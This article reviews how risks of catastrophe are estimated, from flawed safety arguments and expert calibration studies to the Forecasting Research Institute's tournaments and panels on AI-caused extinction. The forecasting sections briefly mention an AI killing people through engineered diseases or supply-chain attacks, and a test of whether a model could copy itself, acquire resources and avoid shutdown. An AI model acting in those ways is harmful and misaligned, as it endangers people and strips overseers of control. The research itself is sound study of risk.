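The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only P(*X*|*A*), the probability of catastrophe given that its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. Then

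P(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Replacing one in a billion with 10<sup>−40</sup> would make almost no difference.

The correction moves an estimate towards P(*X*|not *A*), the risk if the argument fails. Very small estimates therefore usually go up and near-certain ones go down. The table assumes a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw throughout:

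| Argument's figure | Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−40</sup> | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 billion | Just under 1 in a billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99% |
| 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |

In the last row, the chance of escaping catastrophe rises from one in a million to one in 1,000. So model uncertainty does not always justify raising an estimate of disaster, and it hardly affects a figure like 10% unless a flaw is much more likely than assumed here.

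### How often safety arguments fail

To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues began with retractions, the formal withdrawals of published papers. About one in 16,000 papers in a large medical database had been retracted. According to a statistical model, the share would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treated this range as a lower bound on the share of papers with serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

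They also divide possible errors into three kinds. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew that radioactivity heats its interior. The model may leave something out, as at Castle Bravo. The calculation may contain a slip, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculation 99.9%, the whole argument has about a 98.8% chance of being sound.

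Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, so Ord and colleagues think one error per 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. The exploding-star argument took about 30 steps. Even if the chance of a mistake at each step were one in 10,000, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the annual risk calculated in the argument.

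These rates are rough. Medical papers and drug charts are a poor reference class for a physics argument that many experts have checked because the world may depend on it. Many mistakes also do not change the conclusion, and the one that Tegmark and Bostrom found apparently did not.

The risk if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is. They still argue that putting it below 0.15% for the LHC would be overly bold without a substantive argument. This is the weakest part of their case. Even if a strangelet safety argument fails, a catastrophe still requires that strange matter is stable, that negatively charged clumps of it are stable, and that the collider can make them. If each of these has a 1% chance given the one before, the risk after a failed argument is at most one in a million, not one in 1,000. The overall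 figure in the worked example then falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. But a mistake in the underlying theory could make all three conditions more likely at once. The formula shows that 10<sup>−40</sup> is not a believable overall probability, but not that one in a million is the right one.

A second, independent safety argument reduces the uncertainty left by the first. This is Ord and colleagues' answer to the objection that no experiment could ever be safe enough because no argument is certain. It works only if the two arguments are independent, and Kent notes that the cosmic-ray bounds rely on some of the same theory as the case against strangelets. The evidence against atmospheric ignition is stronger in this respect, because laboratory measurements and the behaviour of stars support the calculations.

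A related objection is that the formula would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply is convincing for pencils but less so for colliders, because the proposed mechanisms there are speculative but specific, and someone has to decide how plausible they are. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

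## Expert judgements checked against outcomes

In many fields, unlike collider safety, researchers have recorded experts' estimates in advance and compared them with what happened. In most of these tests, the experts gave ranges that were too narrow. Their estimates were not consistently too high or too low, although some conditions make one or the other more likely.

In 1974 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology piled earth onto an embankment north of Boston until it failed. Seven leading geotechnical engineers, who specialise in soil and foundations, predicted how much extra fill would make it fail. They each gave a best estimate and a range they judged to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. Hynes and Vanmarcke published the results in 1976, and *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise* (Christian, 2007) describes them.

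The embankment failed after 18.7 feet of new fill. The experts' best estimates averaged 15.6 feet, which Christian considers good. But none of the seven ranges contained the true value, when three or four should have. If the ranges had been sound and the errors independent, the chance of seven misses would have been 1 in 128. The errors were probably not independent, since all seven engineers were judging the same clay, so the result is closer to one test than to seven. The experts also gave minimum and maximum values, and only three of these ranges contained the true value.

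Twenty-six audience members also made predictions, with much less time to prepare, and 16 of their 50% ranges contained the true value. Christian does not know why they did better than the experts. The experts' average error was on the safe side, because an engineer who expects failure at 15.6 feet overestimates the danger of adding 17 feet. One embankment is too little evidence to tell whether such engineers are usually cautious.

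### Error bars in physics

Physicists publish an error bar with each measurement, and later measurements show whether it was wide enough. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) gives the example of Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. His value was off by 0.6%, or three of his standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

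Henrion and Fischhoff compared past results for several physical constants with later, more accurate values. They converted the error bars into ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time. In five of six groups of results, the ranges missed the later values 7% to 29% of the time. The sixth group had no misses but contained only seven results.

Physicists also made errors in a shared direction. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value about 17 kilometres a second too low. Six measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well before 1973, but later, more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Physicists commonly made their error bars too short, but these shared errors do not show a general tendency to err high or low.

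Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity, drawn from 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He divided the difference between the two measurements by their combined standard uncertainty. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed a bell curve, this ratio would exceed five in about six of every 10 million pairs.

| Measurements | Differ by more than 2 units | Differ by more than 5 units |
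|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

In medical research, differences above two units were about four times as common as expected, but differences above five units were 35,000 times as common as expected. An error bar can therefore be a fair guide to ordinary errors but almost useless for extreme ones. The laboratories in the last row did not know the expected result or each other's answers, so selective publication cannot explain their disagreements.

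Some of the causes were hard to foresee. For the first five years of an experiment at CERN's Large Electron Positron collider, nobody realised that electric currents leaking from a nearby railway were affecting measurements of a particle's mass.

Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, shows how such extreme errors can arise even if estimates are right on average. Suppose a researcher states the correct standard deviation half the time and a third of the true value the other half. About 5% of estimates will then be off by more than five stated standard deviations, because when the stated value is too small, five stated standard deviations equal only about 1.7 true ones.

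Shlyakhter also checked official projections of American energy production and use in 1990. The ranges were much too narrow. After he excluded the most extreme errors, about a quarter of the cases, overestimates and underestimates were roughly balanced. The projections made in 1987 were somewhat closer than those made in 1983, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so large surprises were about as common as before. He suggests widening new ranges by a factor based on past errors in the same field.

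### Do people overestimate rare events?

In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues published experiments in which people estimated how many Americans died each year from various causes. The participants overestimated deaths from rare causes, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated deaths from common ones, such as stroke and diabetes. They were lay people, so the results do not show how well a doctor or an engineer would judge risks at work.

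People can overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones because they do not know how common each cause is and tend to guess a middling number. News coverage could add to the error by making tornado deaths easier to recall than diabetes deaths.

Professionals can also overestimate. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, too readily accepting untrue statements as true. In a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, nine doctors examined 1,531 patients and gave probabilities of pneumonia that X-rays showed were much too high. The doctors may have feared missing a case more than raising a false alarm.

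But some other professionals are well calibrated. When Murphy and Winkler checked 17,514 rain forecasts by professionals in Chicago, the stated probabilities matched the frequency of rain almost perfectly. These forecasters made the same kind of judgement every day and soon learned whether they were right. Senior doctors in a critical care unit were also well calibrated when they estimated patients' chances of survival.

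Engineers have both overestimated and underestimated repair times. One study compared their estimates of average repair times at nuclear plants with plant records. Nine of the 12 estimates were too long, though 11 were within a factor of four. In another study, engineers considerably underestimated how long it took to repair generators. The direction of error therefore seems to depend more on the task and the consequences of each kind of mistake than on whether the judge is an expert.

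### Scoring experts before using their answers

If experts differ in skill, a panel may do better by giving the good ones more weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for this called the classical model. The experts answer the questions that the organisers care about, along with seed questions from their own field, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn (Cooke and Goossens, 2008, *TU Delft expert judgment data base*).

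For each quantity, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time and above the high value 5% of the time. The three numbers thus create four bands, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. After *N* seed questions, the organisers compare the share of true answers in each band (*s*<sub>i</sub>) with its stated probability (*p*<sub>i</sub>):

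*D* = 2*N* × Σ *s*<sub>i</sub> ln(*s*<sub>i</sub> / *p*<sub>i</sub>)

Σ adds up the results for the four bands. *D* is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance.

With 20 seed questions, the ideal result is 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four bands. An expert who gets 2, 8, 8 and 2 has a *D* of about 1.8 and a score of 0.62. An overconfident expert who gets five in each band has a *D* of about 20.4 and a score of 0.00014. Estimates that are consistently too high or too low also reduce the score, because too many true answers fall in the bands on one side.

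An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges. The model therefore also scores informativeness, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. Calibration scores vary far more than informativeness scores, so the weights depend mostly on calibration. If the overconfident expert above were twice as informative as the better-calibrated one, the better-calibrated expert would still get more than 2,000 times the weight.

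The 2008 database covered 45 panels on subjects such as nuclear safety, volcanoes and water pollution. In one panel, ten specialists gave 90% ranges for eight quantities concerning the reliability of space systems. Of the 80 ranges, 35 missed the true value, when about eight should have. Overconfidence was just as common in later panels. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate.

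Combining experts' estimates can help even when none of the experts is well calibrated. In *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, a study of three African countries, every expert failed the calibration test despite training, because their ranges were too narrow, but the weighted combination passed in all three countries. If the experts' narrow ranges cover different values, the combined distribution can be wide enough to include the true value.

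### Do the weights work on new questions?

Weights will look good on the questions used to set them. A better test is whether they improve answers to other questions, but the true answers to the questions organisers care about seldom become known. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke therefore split the seed questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to test them. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weighting did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weighting doing better in at least 42 studies would be about one in five million.

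This is strong evidence that the weights improve the model's own combined score, but the improvement came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Weighting therefore made the answers more precise but slightly less well calibrated. This is useful, but it does not show that weighting makes experts' probabilities of rare disasters more accurate.

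Critics have also asked whether high scores reflect lasting skill or luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. Scores differed much more among the real experts than among the shuffled sets of answers, so luck alone cannot explain them. Cooke helped design both the method and these tests, but the data are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

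A harder objection is that someone has to judge whether the seed questions resemble the question of interest. This matters because Cooke and Goossens say that skill on general-knowledge questions does not predict skill in an expert's own field. An engineer who is good at estimating pump failures may be no better than others at estimating the probability of a reactor accident that starts in an unfamiliar way. Cooke and Goossens advise against using the method if nobody can find suitable seed questions.

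### How an average can exaggerate a risk

A group's average can be far too high even if its members err equally in both directions. Suppose the true probability of a disaster is 1 in 10,000. Half the experts say 1 in a million and half say 1 in 100, so each is wrong by a factor of 100. The ordinary average is

(0.000001 + 0.01) / 2 ≈ 0.005

or 1 in 200, which is 50 times too high. The geometric average is

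√(0.000001 × 0.01) = 0.0001

which is exactly right. The low estimates hardly affect the ordinary average, because an estimate can fall by only 0.0001 from the true value before it reaches zero but can rise by almost one.

The geometric average is not always better. If the low group said 1 in a billion instead, the ordinary average would barely change, but the geometric average would fall to about 1 in 316,000, which is about 32 times too low.

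Which average to use depends on why the experts disagree. If they are all estimating the same figure, and are as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by that factor, the geometric average is the better estimate. If only one group is right, an outsider with no idea which one should adopt the ordinary average, about 0.5%. It is seldom possible to tell from the estimates alone which situation applies.

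The same problem affects estimates of quantities. Cooke and colleagues describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, and the true number was 200. When the organisers combined the experts' whole probability distributions, the middle of the combined distribution was close to 200. A few high guesses can pull up the average of the middle estimates but have less effect on the middle of a combined distribution.

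Across all the studies, the errors from averaging experts' best guesses were typically 1.46 times as large as those from averaging their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from weighting the distributions by the experts' performance. These results do not show which average to use for the probability of a single disaster, because the experts were estimating quantities and gave a range for each.

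Enlarging a panel does not make its estimates reliable. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) studied more than 10,000 expert forecasts from 40 panels. A few errors were so large that the average error did not stabilize as he added forecasts. One group forecast differed from the true value by eight orders of magnitude. Members of the same panel also tended to err in the same direction, and close agreement among them did not predict accuracy.

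### When estimates are likely to be too high

Asking for percentages may raise estimates of very small risks, because people rarely use percentages below one in everyday life and writing 0.00001% is awkward. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, cites a survey in which respondents gave far lower risks of extinction as "1 in X" than as percentages. The format can therefore greatly change estimates, but the survey doesn't show which answers were closer to the truth, since "1 in X" may itself prompt people to think of lottery odds.

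titotal also describes a "humility bias". An imaginary friend who knows little about volcanoes puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5%, because saying 1% would feel overconfident. Scientists' estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's answer is 700 times too high. The example is invented, but the results on causes of death fit it. The argument assumes that the event really is rare, however. It cannot show that a 10% estimate of extinction from AI is too high without other evidence that the true risk is small.

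Vivid scenarios may have a similar effect. For example, titotal suggests that films about asteroids or killer robots could make such disasters seem more likely. This is plausible and consistent with the causes-of-death experiments, but those experiments did not test experts on unprecedented risks.

A false alarm is weak evidence that a risk was exaggerated unless someone recorded a probability. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses the alarm over H5N1 bird flu, a virus that did not cause the feared human pandemic. That outcome would make an official who had put the chance at 70% look alarmist, but not one who had said 10%. The extensive news coverage gave no probability, so the public could not tell which view officials held.

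The consequences of a mistake can also raise estimates, as they may have done for the doctors who looked for pneumonia. Professionals who will be blamed for missing a disaster, but not for a false alarm, have a reason to estimate too high. This explanation has better support among working experts than vividness does, though the pneumonia study did not test the doctors' motives.

### When estimates are likely to be too low

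Leaving out a cause lowers an estimate, as it did at Castle Bravo, but cautious assumptions elsewhere may more than offset this. Paté-Cornell adds that experts who judge a complex system without a formal model usually don't account for links between failures.

One form of this error is to multiply the probabilities of several steps as if they were independent. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which multiply to 1.6%. If surviving the first stage had raised the chance of surviving each later one to 80%, Trump's overall chance would have been 16%. Trump's victory alone does not prove that 2% was wrong, but Silver later accepted that it had been far too low. titotal, who recounts the case, notes that ignoring the stages would have led forecasters to overestimate other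 outsiders' chances.

The absence of a past disaster can also make people too confident. Before the 2010 blowout of a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, several near misses had shown that the well was dangerous. Paté-Cornell says the crew hoped that a catastrophe would not happen on their watch because none had happened yet. NASA treated its damaged O-rings similarly. The absence of a past disaster seems to encourage low estimates mainly when people have become used to an activity and no longer treat warnings as evidence. Physicists worried about igniting the atmosphere even though that had never happened.

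Disasters also make earlier risk estimates look worse than they were. Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* introduces overconfidence with the example of a Ukrainian minister who put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years" two months before Chernobyl. If he meant the yearly risk for one reactor, his figure was twice the central estimate in the American *Reactor Safety Study* and within a factor of three of the worldwide rate of core melts since then. His estimate was probably too low, but by much less than the timing of the accident suggests.

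There is good evidence that pressure to proceed contributed to the Shuttle managers' low risk estimate of 1 in 100,000. It is harder to say how common this problem is, because investigators usually look for such pressure only after an accident, not after a successful launch that an expert had feared would fail. Experts can also have a motive to give high estimates. titotal suggests that people who work on preventing a catastrophe may be motivated to believe that it is likely, since this makes their work more important.

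## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and later forecasting panels

Researchers who work on AI risk may overestimate it, and forecasters used to ordinary politics may underestimate unprecedented dangers. In 2022 Philip Tetlock's research group, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), recruited people from both groups for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants estimated the probabilities of threats to humanity, defended their estimates to each other, and answered questions that FRI could score within a few years.

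### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general. Superforecasters are people who have been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, where most questions have an answer within two years.

The experts were partly self-selected. In *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), Tetlock's team advertised for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Commenters on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common. One added that 51% of the experts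 had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Participants forecast in four stages from June to October, first alone and then in teams. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments, and FRI gave prizes for good ones. FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

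FRI could pay for accuracy on short-range questions once the answers were known. For questions about dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored best. People who do well at this also tend to do well on short-range questions, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI. But reciprocal scoring rewards knowledge of other people's opinions. If every participant put a risk at 1% when it was really 10%, someone who predicted 1% would get the highest possible score.

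The participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates than the rest. The top fifth of superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so their advantage may come from familiarity rather than insight into the future.

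### What the two groups predicted

These are the median forecasts for disasters caused by AI:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' 3% is the median of just 29 answers and is about eight times the superforecasters' figure. The experts' extinction forecast is 37 times the superforecasters' for 2050 and 200 times for 2030, so the two groups disagreed most, in ratio terms, about the near future.

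The median expert across all fields put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups' estimates were closest for nuclear war and furthest apart for AI. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics. Knowledge of AI can't easily explain that pattern. Some people may think the world is more fragile than others do, or may be more willing to give high estimates.

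Much of the teams' debate was about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a practical way to kill everyone. Doubters argued that millions of people live in remote places, that killing them would take great effort and be of little use to an AI, and that humans would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI could have many methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

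Although their estimates differed, both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters.

### Four months of debate

Few people changed their minds, and neither side moved materially towards the other, even though FRI paid people to be persuasive. If an expert who estimated 3% and a superforecaster who estimated 0.38% had considered each other equally well informed, they might have settled near 1%, the geometric mean of their estimates.

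Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. They think it would be less surprising if participants had looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and had done so more freely when they would not soon be embarrassed by the outcome. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were. The pattern fits this explanation but would also appear if the worried participants were right about a danger still decades away.

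Some participants blamed the format. In comments on FRI's announcement, one described waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the details had faded from memory, and said that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted to set up calls and doubted that written comment threads were adequate. FRI later ran a smaller project that included calls.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 FRI knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It reports the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI. This table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems achieved:

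| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The four results were not independent, since a general speed-up in AI raised every score. The forecasters' misses are therefore closer to one large error than to four, as with the seven engineers who misjudged the same embankment. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

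Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters. They were more accurate where technology moved quickly and less accurate where it moved slowly. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, but a different mix of topics might have changed that result.

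Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. It may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

FRI explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Skill barely improves a forecaster's score on such questions. Suppose 20 independent events each have a true probability of 5%, and forecasts are scored by average squared error, where lower is better. A forecaster who correctly says 5% every time can expect a score of 0.0475, while one who says 0% every time can expect 0.05, which is almost as good. There is also a 36% chance that none of the events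 happens, and then the forecaster who said 0% scores better.

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but their own answers only partly support the conclusion that they therefore underestimated the danger. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked both groups to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as much, arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Even assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median was half of what the experts gave without that assumption. Most of the gap was therefore about what advanced AI would do rather than when it would arrive.

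FRI also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, many of them poor tests of skill, the analysis could have missed a modest link. But the scores so far give no reason to favor either 0.38% or 3% over the other.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

FRI also asked 912 college graduates the extinction questions. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' median and the experts'.

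In a follow-up survey of the same group, FRI first showed respondents ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), lightning killing someone during their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their own estimates by completing the phrase "1 in X". The median for AI-caused extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop, and the median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

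The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so the low answers may reflect the lottery associations of "1 in X" or the examples of lightning and presidents. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to randomly assign people to four groups: percentages with and without the examples, and "1 in X" with and without them. Readers of FRI's announcement disagreed about which cause mattered more. One proposed showing some people the rare events as percentages and having others answer in "1 in X" form after seeing everyday examples such as the roll of a die. Until someone runs such an experiment, researchers cannot attribute the 600,000-fold drop to the format alone.

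The lower answers may also be less accurate. The superforecasters put extinction from natural causes alone at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. If that is roughly right, 1 in 15 million for all causes together is far too low. Most respondents probably had no settled opinion about the size of the risk and based their answers on cues in the question.

An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the question format to have a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But an effect of only a hundredfold would still turn the experts' 3% into about 1 in 3,300. No published study seems to have tested both formats on AI experts, although *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* lists better methods for eliciting low probabilities among FRI's plans. In the interview *Ezra Karger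 on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director conceded that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

### What divides sceptical and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023 FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and asked them to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. Effective altruists and staff of Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, had suggested them. FRI picked both groups for their opposing views, so their estimates don't represent those of forecasters or experts in general.

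The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant at 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who had changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the other side's arguments. Lack of effort probably does not explain the stalemate, since the median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's case well.

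FRI had hoped to find "cruxes", meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put the chance of this at about 1%. If it happened, their estimate of the probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

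That sounds like a decisive test, but the sceptics did not expect it to change their minds. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%

This gives an *x* of about 0.09%. The sceptics' estimate would hardly change in the outcome they considered 99% likely. Using both groups' expectations, FRI calculated that one of its best cruxes would narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points by 2030.

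Although their headline estimates differed, the two groups gave similar answers to some other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at over 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. Sceptics saw a 30% chance, and concerned participants a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. But when FRI asked in what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

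Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that endanger humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants began from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

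The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of FRI's summary objected that the group might not trust such arguments on other subjects. Another thought this trust followed from the group's position, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would come about. Both points seem fair, but neither shows whether the argument about AI is sound.

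FRI also found that members of both groups would revise their estimates considerably if their peers did, so the opinions within each group are not independent.

### Newer panels

The tournament was held four years ago, and AI has changed a great deal since then. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes FRI's newer panel, in which the same 339 experts from industry, universities and policy make forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

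In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, FRI asked about AI-caused catastrophe, which it again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panel members gave forecasts for two scenarios, according to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. FRI has also asked AI models for their own forecasts. The table gives the medians for human experts and for the models:

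| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, no scenario | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Assuming rapid progress multiplies the experts' figures by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about twelve for 2030. Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by the same factor, because a world with rapid progress might also have weak regulation or fierce competition between countries, and part of the extra risk could come from those. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses an election to illustrate the problem. If voters turn to a party because the economy is already failing, a forecast of the economy after that party wins will look bad even if the party does no harm.

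The experts' 5% for 2100 is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. The two panels have different members, and the answer can depend a great deal on whom an organiser invites, so the lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried.

Estimates also depend on what experts mean by "catastrophe". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. FRI's experts gave 0.3% for roughly the same period. The two panels almost certainly had different kinds of events in mind.

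The models' forecasts come from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which FRI launched in September 2026 and runs weekly. FRI gives the same questions to four leading AI models, each from a different model family, and takes the median. According to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits a probability with a short explanation. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% at launch. Because the models can read published human estimates, including FRI's own, their forecasts are probably not independent of those estimates.

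FRI's case for trusting the models rests on their short-range record. In July 2026, it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models probably matched superforecasters on its test questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that FRI compared models that kept improving with human forecasts from July 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and updated little. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection matters because discussion and updating usually improve human forecasts.

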